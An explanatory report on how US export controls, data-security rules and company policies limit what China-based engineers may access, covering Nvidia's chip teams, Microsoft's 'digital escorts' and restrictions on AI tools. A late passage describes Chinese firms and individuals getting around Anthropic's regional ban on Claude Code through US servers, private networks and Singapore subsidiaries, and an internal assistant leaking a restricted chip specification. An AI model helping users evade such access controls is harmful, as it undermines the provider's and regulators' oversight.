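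Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. The suspension also applied to its own foreign staff. Chow's report called these employees "foreign-born", but the legal category is narrower and excludes green-card holders.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was therefore under tighter control for four days. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, Just Security reported, and Anthropic began to restore access.

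Mayer Brown's lawyers called the June letter novel partly because it controlled the models themselves, whereas even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights. Information also meets the legal definition of technology only if it helps to develop, produce or use some other item, and the Commerce Department did not identify one.

The letter was also new in treating use of a model over the internet as a release. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but no copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

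The order's worldwide scope is even harder to reconcile with the second legal ground, because those rules concern military intelligence in China and Russia, yet the order also cut off Canadians. Mayer Brown did accept that the models' reported abilities gave some factual support to the concern about foreign intelligence services. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The controls have since been lifted, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

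The episode had no reported connection to staff in China. But a similar letter would require an employer to cut off an engineer in Shanghai because of location, even if the engineer were American, and a Chinese colleague in California because of nationality. Just Security, citing The Information, also reported that administration officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US laboratories from frontier models. Industry opposition kept that idea out of an executive order in June, but the letter put it into effect at one company for two weeks.

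### Does the November 2026 rule on remote computing apply?

BIS published its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Since the first chip controls, Chinese companies had been unable to buy the best Nvidia chips but had rented time on them abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes that gap. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country, or Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

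The amount is more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculated that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s, would exceed it. Data centres can also need a licence if they begin providing such access after the chips have arrived.

The rule probably does not apply to an American company's own staff in China. An Azure engineer who logs in from Shanghai to a cluster in Singapore works for a company based in Redmond, Washington, and AnJie Broad notes that having Chinese employees does not determine whether a customer falls under the rule. Most engineers would also use far fewer than 758 H100s, although a team training large models might use more.

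It is unclear whether the rule covers an American company's subsidiary in China. The rule applies to a company if it or its parent has headquarters in China, so a Shanghai subsidiary with its own head office could arguably qualify even though its ultimate parent is American. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as covering entities "located in" China, which would clearly include the subsidiary. But BIS's own summary refers to headquarters, and its stated aim is to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models. The narrower reading fits both better. Even so, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for data centres that US companies operate, so a cautious company would want advice before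 giving a large team in China access to a foreign cluster.

The company could also use machines in the United States. The rule applies to chips that have left the country, so it does not cover an engineer in Shanghai who runs a job on a server in Virginia. The ordinary export rules still apply to any controlled source code or technology the engineer receives through that connection.

### Personal data and the employment contract

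The Justice Department's Data Security Program concerns data about people, so it can restrict an employee whose work has nothing to do with chips or secret code. The department published the rule in the Federal Register in January 2025 as *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It is Part 202 of Title 28 of the federal regulations, and it took effect on 8 April 2025, according to Jackson Lewis, a US employment law firm.

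The rule restricts dealings with countries of concern, including China, and with covered persons. Covered persons include foreign individuals who mainly live in China and any company organised under Chinese law, so an American company's Chinese subsidiary counts even if the parent owns all of it. Foreign individuals who work for such a company also count, wherever outside the United States they live.

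Citizenship matters less under this rule than in export control. The rule treats anyone in the United States as a US person, so a Chinese citizen in Seattle is normally not a covered person. An American in Suzhou is not one either. But the Attorney General can designate particular people and companies as covered persons.

The Justice Department's rule covers employment contracts because a job, like a sale, can give someone access to data. The department prohibits data brokerage, such as selling a dataset to a covered person, but only restricts vendor, employment and investment agreements that give access to the same data. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Issues Final Rule*, the department excluded employment from its definition of brokerage so that the two categories would not overlap. In an example in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a data scientist would have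 administrator rights to download and transmit bulk financial data. The company may hire this person only if it meets the conditions for a restricted transaction.

For most data, the restrictions apply only to "bulk" quantities. Each kind of data has its own threshold for what counts as bulk, according to the full text reproduced by ReadRegs.

| Kind of data | Amount that counts as bulk |
|---|---|
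| Human genomic data | More than 100 US persons |
| Other human 'omic data, such as data on proteins | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | More than 1,000 US persons |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 US devices |
| Personal health data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Personal financial data | More than 10,000 US persons |
| Certain linked identifiers, such as names with account or device numbers | More than 100,000 US persons |

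If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest relevant threshold applies. A company has to count everything it shared with the same person over the previous 12 months, so it cannot avoid the threshold by sending small batches. Data can still count as bulk data after the company removes names or encrypts the file. Some data has no minimum, including location data for listed government sites and sensitive data marketed as being about government staff.

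A company can make a restricted contract lawful by meeting security requirements from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It has to name a responsible official, keep an inventory of its equipment, control logins and record who uses them. It must protect the data itself by removing or masking fields, encrypting records or blocking access, in any combination that prevents the covered person from seeing data that is identifiable or easy to decrypt. The company must also run a compliance programme and have its restricted transactions audited.

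The engineer may therefore take the job and work on the system, but generally may not read the records in usable form. The rule is stricter for bulk genomic and other 'omic data. CustomsMobile's *Authorization to conduct restricted transactions* reproduces a clause that removes this data from the restricted category, and the rule prohibits giving covered persons access to it, so even with encryption the contract is unlawful without an exemption or licence. Routine dealings within a corporate group, such as payroll, are exempt, but building a product from patient records would be unlikely to qualify.

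### One engineer and three requests

Suppose a Chinese citizen employed by an American company's Shanghai subsidiary asks colleagues in California for the design files of an advanced data-centre chip, a health dataset on 12,000 Americans and the weights of an unreleased model.

The design files need an export licence because they are technology for a controlled chip, and opening them in Shanghai counts as exporting them to China. Showing them on a video call would also require a licence. The data rule does not apply because the files contain no personal data, and the November rule does not affect the licence requirement. Without a licence, the colleagues have to refuse.

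Health records are not normally "technology", so export controls are unlikely to apply to the second request. But the engineer is a covered person, and 12,000 people is above the threshold of 10,000. The company can involve the engineer only if it meets the CISA requirements, which would probably mean giving access to masked records or to a system that hides them. Splitting the data into two files of 6,000 people would not help if both were sent within a year, because the threshold applies to the year's total. A single extract of 9,000 would fall below it if the company sent no other such data that year. If the dataset included the genomes of more than 100 of these people, the company generally could not provide it at all.

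The weights are the hardest of the three to classify. The entry that would have controlled them no longer applies, and unless the government has sent the company a letter like Anthropic's, no export rule requires a licence for weights as such. The company would still have to consider whether this model contains or can produce controlled technology, and whether it knows of a forbidden end user, such as a military intelligence agency. The data rule could also apply if the company trained the model on the health dataset and the model can reproduce records from it. If none of these restrictions applies, the company may lawfully send the weights to Shanghai, although they could be its most valuable file, and whether it does so is a matter for its own security policy.

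The answers change if the same requests come from other people.

| Who asks | Chip design files | Health data on 12,000 Americans | Unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Licence needed | Restricted; CISA requirements apply | No standing licence rule for weights as such |
| American citizen in Shanghai | Licence needed | Depends on the employer | Same |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa in California | Deemed export; exempt from the 2022 chip controls under BIS's 2022 guidance, but other controls may apply | Normally unrestricted | Same, though a letter could cover foreign persons in the US |
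| Chinese citizen with a green card in California | No licence needed | Normally unrestricted | Same, and not a foreign person under such a letter |

The American's access to the health data depends on which company employs them. If the US parent employs the American directly, the contract is not with a covered person. If the Shanghai subsidiary does, the parent would probably be giving the data to the subsidiary, which is a covered person, and the CISA requirements would apply again.

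## Dividing the work so that staff in China do not see core technology

Companies try to decide in advance which parts of a project each team may see, and then give the team in China tasks that need only those parts. With thousands of engineers in several countries, it would be slow to judge separately each request from China for chip files, health data or model weights. One careless colleague could also break the law by sharing a screen.

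### Technology control plans and access tiers

Companies usually set this out in a technology control plan. Guidance from NNSA, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, recommends one for any organisation that has such technology and either employs foreign nationals or often meets them. A standard plan has six elements:

- Management commitment means that senior managers formally back the plan and give someone the authority to enforce it.
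- Physical security covers locks, badges and separate rooms for controlled hardware and documents.
- Information security covers logins, encryption and permissions on files and machines.
- Personnel screening establishes who may have access before they get it.
- Training teaches staff what they may share and with whom.
- Self-evaluation is the company's own regular check that people follow the plan.

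Universities that do controlled research also use security plans. According to its *Security Plans*, the University of Massachusetts writes a plan for each project, and a university office must approve it before work starts. Everyone on the project must complete training, attend a briefing and sign the plan before any controlled material arrives.

A single laboratory can manage without standing access tiers, but a company with thousands of engineers needs them. Just Security proposes that AI companies base these tiers on how much damage a person could do with their access. Most employees would be in the lowest tier because they never need controlled information. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, would be in higher tiers. The top tier would contain the few who can copy raw model weights or switch off a model's safeguards.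 Screening would become stricter with each tier.

The proposal is meant for foreign employees at American laboratories and applies only partly to staff in China. Careful screening may help a Chinese citizen in California get a licence to see a controlled chip design, but sharing the design with even a screened engineer in Shanghai still requires an export licence. For the most sensitive hardware, the tiers therefore have to account for location as well as trust.

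Employees can also learn secrets from an AI model without opening a file. Suppose an engineer isn't allowed to read a chip's specification, but the company's internal assistant can search all its technical documents. The engineer asks how the chip's memory controller works, and the assistant explains it. The file log shows only that the assistant opened the specification, as it does many times a day. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log what employees ask internal models and what the models answer. These logs can deter misuse, help the company find violations, and provide records if it later reports a violation to the government.

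Logging alone would reveal the leak only afterwards. To prevent it, the assistant would have to search only documents that the person asking is allowed to open. Even that may miss some routes, since people often use models without logging in to them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written after the June 2026 export order, warned companies about models embedded in internal tools, autonomous agents and systems that forward prompts automatically. A foreign employee with such a tool may be using a controlled model without knowing it.

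### Nvidia: the layout without the source

The most detailed public account of a divided project is about Nvidia. 管 and colleagues interviewed unnamed Nvidia staff in China for LatePost in November 2026, and several of the details below rest on one person's memory.

According to one employee, engineers in China have never been able to see the RTL code for Nvidia's GPUs. RTL (register-transfer level) code describes a digital circuit, including what values the chip stores at each tick of its clock and what logic produces the next values. Software translates this code into a long list of connected logic gates. Physical implementation turns that list into a layout that has to be fast enough without using too much power.

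An engineer who has the RTL can read how a part of the chip works and adapt it for another design. The gate list describes the same circuit but is far harder to understand, just as a compiled program is harder to understand than its source code. A company can therefore hand over the later stages of the work while withholding the most readable and reusable version of the design. Engineers can also test the chip without the RTL by feeding inputs to a simulation or a finished chip and comparing the outputs with the expected results.

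The division has exceptions. On some of Nvidia's central processors, and on the Tegra chips it makes for game consoles and tablets, the Chinese team joined earlier and helped with the architecture. The strictest limits seem to apply to the high-performance GPUs used in data centres.

If the employee is right that the RTL was off limits from the team's beginning, the rule dates from the mid-2000s, long before the 2022 export controls. In that case, it was probably meant to protect intellectual property, and the export controls later gave the company a legal reason to keep it. Withholding the RTL does not make all the team's remaining work lawful, though, because layout data for a restricted chip can itself be controlled technology.

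Nvidia's public statements are consistent with this account but much less specific. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company planned a research centre in Shanghai. According to Евроком's summary, the centre would study Chinese customers' needs and ways to meet US restrictions, while core design and production would stay outside China to comply with rules on transferring intellectual property. A person close to the matter said Nvidia was only renting new space for existing staff. The Nvidia spokesperson's denial, also quoted in CNBC's *Nvidia says it is not sending GPU designs to China*, covers only designs sent to China to be modified for export compliance. It does not address what design data the physical-implementation engineers receive for their ordinary work.

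### Testing chips that are somewhere else

Before 2022, a Chinese team could test a sample of a new chip on a bench in Shanghai. One employee told 管 and colleagues that Nvidia moved part of the testing to machine rooms in India after export rules made that difficult for some advanced GPUs. Engineers who did not travel there ran their tests remotely from China.

The remote option keeps the hardware out of China and lets Nvidia keep using people who know the product. But some faults, such as those caused by heat or a bad connection, are easier to find in person, and someone in India then has to take the measurements. The company must also control what the engineer sees on the screen, because sharing that information can itself count as an export.

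A person close to Nvidia's Chinese business said that during 2026 the company also restricted some low-level software interfaces that it had previously opened to the Chinese teams. Such interfaces let programmers control the hardware closely or see what it is doing. Losing access to one can leave engineers unable to tell what is happening inside a system they know well.

In one employee's example, headquarters sends the team 100 test cases. The engineers can run all of them and return the results, but if some fail, they can hardly investigate further without the source code.

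Suppose 97 tests pass and three fail. An engineer with the source code would look up which code the three tests share, guess at the fault, change a line and rerun the tests, perhaps several times in an afternoon. An engineer without it can still vary the inputs and find out, say, that the tests fail only with very large batches of data. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the fault is in the library, the driver, the chip or the test, so the engineer has to send the results to a colleague who can read the code. If that colleague is in California, their working days barely overlap, and each new guess can take a day.

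The arrangement works as a security measure because an engineer who left for a competitor could describe the three failures but could not take the code needed to explain them. The employee described the job as "test executor".

### The core software that Shanghai does write

Nvidia's staff in China do some of its important work. Many of the software engineers there write code that customers all over the world use. 管 and colleagues found that the Shanghai manager who leads work on TensorRT-LLM is also responsible for releasing new versions. Other engineers on the mainland work on CUTLASS, a library for the matrix arithmetic that AI models rely on, and on the compiler for a related programming language called CuTe DSL.

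This software is important, since a fast GPU is of limited use without it. The likely reason for the difference is that Nvidia already publishes much of the source code for CUTLASS, TensorRT-LLM and its NCCL communication library. Keeping published code from an engineer in Shanghai would protect nothing, and export rules generally exclude it. The RTL is secret, and a competitor could use it to shorten years of design work. Nvidia therefore seems to divide the work less by how important a component is than by whether it is still secret.

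Nvidia's Chinese teams have also had a broad role in driving software. The company hired Wu Xinzhou, a former head of autonomous driving at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, in August 2023, and by that December its driving team in China had almost 300 people. They adapt the software to particular cars, check it and take part in road tests. Carmakers differ a lot in how much software they can write themselves, so Nvidia's engineers have to work closely with the customer rather than just run a list of tests sent from abroad.

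Nvidia may change these arrangements. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 over his alleged relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The board also formed a National Security and Export Control Committee made up only of independent directors, according to Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to this committee as well as to the chief executive, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, published while Colette Kress was interim chief executive. Nvidia has announced no new limits on what its engineers in China may see, and the employees interviewed shortly before Huang's return said their work was continuing as usual.

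### Microsoft Research Asia: subjects that are off limits

Hiding part of a project from staff works better in chip design, which is already divided into stages, than in a research laboratory, where researchers need to understand their whole experiment and expect to publish it. At Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft has instead ruled out work on some subjects and with some partners.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, described these limits in written answers to senators after a US Senate hearing on AI in September 2023. Smith (2023) said that Microsoft's controls on its AI work in China went beyond what export law required. The laboratory did not do joint research with people at Chinese military institutes or give their students internships, fellowships or grants. It also refused to work with any academic in China whose university was on the US government's Entity List, which names organisations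 subject to extra export restrictions, or its Unverified List, which names those whose reliability officials could not confirm. It ruled out collaborations in China on "sensitive AI use cases" such as facial recognition and synthetic media (artificially generated images, sound or video).

The rules on partners address an old criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats invite Microsoft to advise Congress on CCP AI race* attacked Microsoft for once working on AI research with a university run by the Chinese military.

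Smith told lawmakers in 2023 that Microsoft did no research in China on quantum computing and other sensitive technologies, Reuters reported in August 2026. This is a stronger statement than the written answer on faces and synthetic media, which refers to "collaborations" and, read literally, would allow the laboratory to study facial recognition without an outside partner. Smith may not have intended that distinction.

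The choice of research subjects matters more at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory than it would at a secretive one because, according to Smith, the laboratory makes its research public and freely available worldwide. Once a result is public, Microsoft has little control over who uses it. The company had already learned this with MS Celeb, a database of celebrities' faces that it put on the internet and withdrew in 2019. When senators asked how often people in China had accessed the database, Smith replied that Microsoft had no data on where users were. If Microsoft does not want the Chinese authorities to benefit from a line of research, the simplest course is not to do it in Beijing.

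Less is known about the laboratory's access to the newest AI models. Reuters reported that export controls limit Microsoft's engineers in China but did not name any models, so it is unclear whether researchers in Beijing can use OpenAI's latest systems, or whether they can do so before release. Export law alone would not explain a general ban, since the government never enforced its planned control on model weights. Any such limit would more likely come from Microsoft's own policy or its agreements with OpenAI. Microsoft has not withdrawn all language-model work from China, since its search group was still recruiting for it in Suzhou.

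The company applies a different kind of limit to user data. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether an engineer in China could reach what an American child had typed into Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot. Smith answered "I don't believe so" and offered to check (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). According to the later written answer, engineers outside the United States had no standing access to chats linked to names, but they could obtain chats without the account details when an engineering task required it. Those chats could still contain a name, school or address that the child had typed.

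### AI tools as a new boundary

Programmers increasingly use AI assistants to write, test and repair code. Whether staff in China may use one can depend on its maker's terms as well as on their employer.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming assistant Claude Code, does not allow people to use its services in mainland China. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to companies controlled from an unsupported region such as China, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses headquartered in such a region. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law could compel these companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

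The two rules catch different people.

| Who wants to use Claude | Rule on location | Rule on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer in Shanghai at an American company's subsidiary | Barred | Not barred |
| Engineer in Shanghai at a Chinese company | Barred | Barred |
| Engineer in Singapore at a Chinese company's subsidiary | Not barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen in Seattle at an American company | Not barred | Not barred |

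A joint venture split exactly in half would be a borderline case. Neither partner would own a majority, but Anthropic's wording covers control in general and gives majority ownership only as an example.

*US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) notes that ChatGPT is also unavailable in China. Chinese businesses can still use OpenAI's models through Azure, so OpenAI does not seem to apply an ownership rule as broad as Anthropic's, at least to sales through Microsoft. An employer in Shanghai may be able to offer its staff an OpenAI model through Azure even though they cannot lawfully sign up for ChatGPT.

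The best evidence of how multinational employers read these terms comes from banks in Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland and where American companies have mostly set their own limits. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs removed Claude from the internal AI platform that its Hong Kong bankers used, according to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says*. The bank had consulted Anthropic and decided to read its contract strictly. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available. Anthropic said that it had never officially supported Claude in Hong Kong, so the bank was enforcing an existing term.

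In June, JPMorgan Chase also blocked its Hong Kong staff from using Claude, again because of the wording of its agreement with Anthropic, according to people cited in Reuters' *JPMorgan blocks Claude access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports*. The decision came within days of the US export order, and Semafor's *JPMorgan restricts Anthropic in Hong Kong* described the bank as under pressure from both the government and Anthropic. In each case, an American bank's staff lost the tool because of where they worked.

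If banks apply the terms this strictly in Hong Kong, they would have even less reason to allow Claude in Shanghai, where Anthropic explicitly bans it. Some technology companies may have been less strict. One Nvidia employee had heard that the company was discussing whether staff in China could keep using Claude Code. This is hearsay that Nvidia has not confirmed, but if it is accurate, some of Nvidia's engineers in China were still using the tool in November 2026, more than a year after Anthropic tightened its terms.

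Claude Code has become popular with Chinese programmers despite the ban, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says*. Individuals can rent a server in the United States and send their traffic through it. A source quoted in People Matters' *Alibaba tells employees to stop using Claude Code* pointed out that the limits are easier to enforce on companies because they have more to lose from breaking a contract or a regulation. Even so, The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* summarises a Financial Times report that companies such as ByteDance were getting around the ban through cloud services, private networks and subsidiaries in Singapore.

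Chinese employers have started to impose bans of their own. In July 2026 Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code at work and to use its own tool, Qoder, instead. A few days earlier, developers had found that Claude Code checked a user's time zone and network settings and put subtle markers into the prompts it sent to Anthropic. An Anthropic employee said this was an experiment, begun in March, to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation. In June Anthropic had accused Alibaba of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. Both Anthropic and Alibaba barred Alibaba's engineers from using Claude Code.

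### Where the division breaks down

Permissions control files and machines much better than they control conversation. In its guidance, NNSA warns about informal technical exchanges by telephone, by email and in person, and debugging produces many of these. When an engineer in Shanghai reports three failed tests, a colleague in California may naturally explain how the circuit handles large batches, which can reveal part of what the company is withholding. The slower the official route, the more tempting it is to solve the problem on a call.

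Dividing the work also does not protect the part that the team in China holds. Zuhair reports in *More AI Engineers Are Now Working for Huawei* that Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said former Nvidia engineers in China were now working for Huawei, which makes competing AI chips. Huawei was trying to improve its software as well as its chips. An engineer who spent years making models run faster on Nvidia's hardware would be valuable for the software work without having seen any RTL. Dally's remark does not show that anyone took confidential files, and probably only a few engineers moved to Huawei, given Nvidia's low turnover in China.

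Narrower tasks make engineers easier to replace. The employee who described the 100 test cases worried that AI coding agents were getting better at this kind of work and that the job would become "very dangerous" to hold. The restrictions keep engineers from reading the source code to find faults, which is work that would make them harder to replace.

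## Supervised and gated remote access to sensitive systems

Some jobs are hard to divide the way Nvidia divides chip design. When a cloud service breaks, the person who understands the fault usually needs to look at the live system, or at least tell somebody else what to type into it. Microsoft and TikTok both let staff in China do such work without giving them unrestricted access. Microsoft placed a security-cleared American between its engineers in China and the Pentagon's cloud, while staff at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had to go through a gateway to reach data on TikTok's American users.

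### A support request, step by step

The investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed Microsoft's "digital escorts" in July 2025. By then Microsoft had used them for nearly a decade on Defense Department systems, including those that hold the most sensitive unclassified data, some of which directly supports military operations.

Suppose one of these systems needs a bug fixed. A Microsoft engineer in China files an online ticket to take on the work, and an escort in the United States picks it up. The two meet on Microsoft Teams, where the engineer briefly describes the job and sends all the commands for the fix. After limited inspection, the escort pastes them into the federal system, which the engineer never logs in to.

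Other jobs included updating a firewall and reviewing logs to find the cause of a fault. An engineer who diagnoses a fault from logs learns something about what they contain, so information presumably also flowed from the federal system to China. People involved in the work told ProPublica that the foreign engineers learned details of the federal cloud that hackers could exploit.

Microsoft designed the escort system around a Pentagon rule that anyone who handles such data must be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Officials suggested that the company hire Americans to maintain the cloud instead. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, told ProPublica that this was a nonstarter because the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

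Microsoft interpreted the arrangement as giving access only to the escort, while the engineer just gave instructions. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's IT agency, later described it in much the same way.

### What the escorts could judge

In January 2025 Insight Global, a contractor that supplied escorts, advertised for more escorts at a starting wage of $18 an hour. Applicants needed a "secret" security clearance, while the advertisement described particular technical skills as "highly preferred" or "nice to have". ProPublica used LinkedIn to compile a list of more than 100 escorts and Insight Global workers. Most had recently left the military and so already had clearances.

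One current escort, speaking anonymously, said that the firm's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft staff in China, and that the escorts could not tell whether the commands were safe. People who defend the system describe similar limits. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on it, said escorts were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information. He said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious, the escorts would have no idea.

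An escort could notice a customer's records on the screen, end the session and file a report, but could not reliably tell whether an update closed a security hole or opened a new one.

US guidelines for maintenance work inside restricted offices had long addressed the problem of unqualified escorts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology says that people who escort uncleared or foreign technicians must be technically qualified as well as cleared. In a server room, even an unqualified escort might see a technician open the wrong cabinet, but the equivalent in the cloud may be one line in a long script, which is harder to spot.

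Insight Global said it checked applicants' technical abilities and trained them. Microsoft said it had other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviews the request. The company would not explain how Lockbox works, so it is hard to say how much it made up for any gap in the escorts' skills. Those skills would matter much less if a qualified engineer read every command before the escort entered it, but not if the reviewer only confirmed that the request was legitimate.

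### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

Microsoft has said that it disclosed the escorts to the government and that the government approved them. ProPublica obtained the security plan Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. The 125-page plan states, about two-thirds of the way through, that "non-screened personnel" who need access will work through a screened operator. It does not mention China or foreign engineers, or that the operator may be a contractor from a staffing company.

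Officials who read the plan could have learned that escorts existed without realising who was being escorted. When ProPublica first asked about the practice, a DISA spokesperson consulted more than three dozen people at the agency and found none who knew about it. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, had not known either. He later called it a case of not asking the vendor "the perfect question", but also said Microsoft should admit it was wrong.

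A former Microsoft employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed the idea before the company adopted it. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained about it to a Defense Department hotline and to members of Congress. DISA's inspector general interviewed him under oath, closed the case that August and passed his information to the agency's management.

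### Withdrawal and new rules

Microsoft withdrew its China-based engineers from Pentagon cloud support on 18 July 2025, three days after the first article, according to AFP's *Microsoft halts China-based tech support for Pentagon systems* (2025). The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an order to protect the department's technology from supply-chain attacks by adversaries such as China and Russia. The order gave the chief information officer's staff 15 days to issue detailed guidance, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth calls on DOD CIO to protect tech supply chain* (2025). Hegseth also announced a two-week review to look for similar arrangements elsewhere in the department.

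ProPublica reported later in July that under the same arrangement, engineers in China had also helped maintain a separate government cloud used by parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce Departments. This cloud holds less sensitive material, although the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it to support criminal and civil investigations. Microsoft said it was taking "similar steps" there but did not specify them.

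In August Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust", ProPublica reported. Such a letter is milder than a "cure notice", which can lead the government to end a contract. He also ordered an outside audit of the escort programme and opened an investigation into whether the China-based staff had put anything harmful in the code.

Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. The rules the Pentagon issued in September are looser. According to ProPublica, they exclude personnel from China but allow those from "non-adversarial countries" to work on the department's cloud under escort. The escort must be technically qualified in the system or code concerned, a requirement meant to correct the mismatch in skills between escorts and engineers. Companies must also keep logs that identify the worker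 and the escort, give their countries of origin, and record the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

The defence authorisation law that President Trump signed in December 2025 made the exclusion permanent policy. It requires the defence secretary to prohibit direct or indirect access to the department's cloud from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. The secretary also had to brief Congress by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years, including on any security incidents.

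Accounts of the law disagree about whom it bars. ProPublica says it bars people based in countries of concern, and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) says it bars people physically located there. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), a trade analysis, says that section 1692 bars citizens of those countries. The first reading would exclude an American in Suzhou but not a Chinese citizen with a green card in Seattle, while GovWin's would exclude the Chinese citizen but not the American.

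GovWin may have relied on older wording. Its summary closely follows a House amendment from that September, Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), which did use citizenship as a criterion. The amendment's title referred to people "who are not citizens of the United States or allied countries", but the final section's title, as GovWin gives it, refers only to "certain individuals".

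The amendment also defined indirect access to include obtaining information about a system's configuration, network layout, security controls or access logs, even under an American's supervision. An engineer in Beijing who watched the escort's screen without sending a command would have broken that rule.

In June 2026 another Republican representative filed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Ogles, 2026), a proposal about software flaws apparently meant for the next annual defence bill. It would require IT suppliers with staff or customers in China to sign an agreement before they could win or renew Pentagon contracts. Suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon about flaws in the products it buys before privately telling anyone else. This would conflict with China's two-day reporting rule if a Chinese subsidiary reported first. The proposal would also forbid early disclosure to any company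 organised under Chinese law. Read literally, that includes a supplier's own subsidiary in Shanghai, whose engineers could then hardly help fix an unpublished flaw.

### SharePoint and the search for harm

In July 2025 Microsoft also announced that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had exploited flaws in SharePoint, its software for storing and sharing documents. They reached the systems of hundreds of companies and government agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration. The attacks had begun by 7 July. Microsoft released a fix the next day, but the hackers got around it, so the company issued a stronger one.

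The attacks hit the version of SharePoint that customers run on their own servers. ProPublica found that a team in China had maintained this version for years, and it viewed screenshots from Microsoft's work-tracking system that showed staff there had recently been fixing bugs. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team, that a manager reviewed its code, and that the company was already moving the work elsewhere.

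This arrangement differs from digital escorting. The SharePoint team changed the product itself, so a malicious change could reach every customer who installed the update. But the team's supervisor was an engineer, who should be much better than a typical escort at recognising a suspicious change. Code review still does not prevent someone from learning about a flaw before customers have the fix.

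Nobody has shown publicly that the China-based team played any part in the SharePoint attacks. Hackers can find flaws in software by studying a copy of it, so they did not need a source at Microsoft.

No public evidence shows that any of the escorted engineers attacked a government system or stole data from one. A federal board that investigated the 2023 theft of about 60,000 State Department emails by Chinese hackers blamed Microsoft's security lapses, but its report did not mention digital escorts. Harry Coker, a former CIA and National Security Agency executive, wondered whether escorting might explain some past attacks, but he offered no example.

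In July 2026, about a year after the first article, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The escorts could not recognise malicious code when they entered it, so the fact that they reported none is poor evidence that there was none. To find out, investigators would have to reconstruct what each command did, and how well they can do that depends on the old logs.

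### The case for supervised access

Microsoft originally justified escorting on grounds of cost. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the practice, said it also let the company "go to market faster". He considered the remaining risk minimal because escorts received training and the systems kept audit logs.

Expertise is probably a stronger argument than either. Erickson said that only the people who work on the underlying cloud service know how to repair it when it fails. If they are in Shanghai, refusing their help may leave a military system broken for longer. He also saw no reason to suspect colleagues because of the country they came from. That is a fair point about the engineers' characters, but Chinese authorities could pressure even an honest person.

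Crowley recalled asking a federal official whether only US citizens had worked on the code in a product from another supplier, such as IBM, and the official could not say. Governments routinely run code that foreigners wrote. But a supplier can test an ordinary product before release, while a command that an escort pastes into a live system takes effect immediately.

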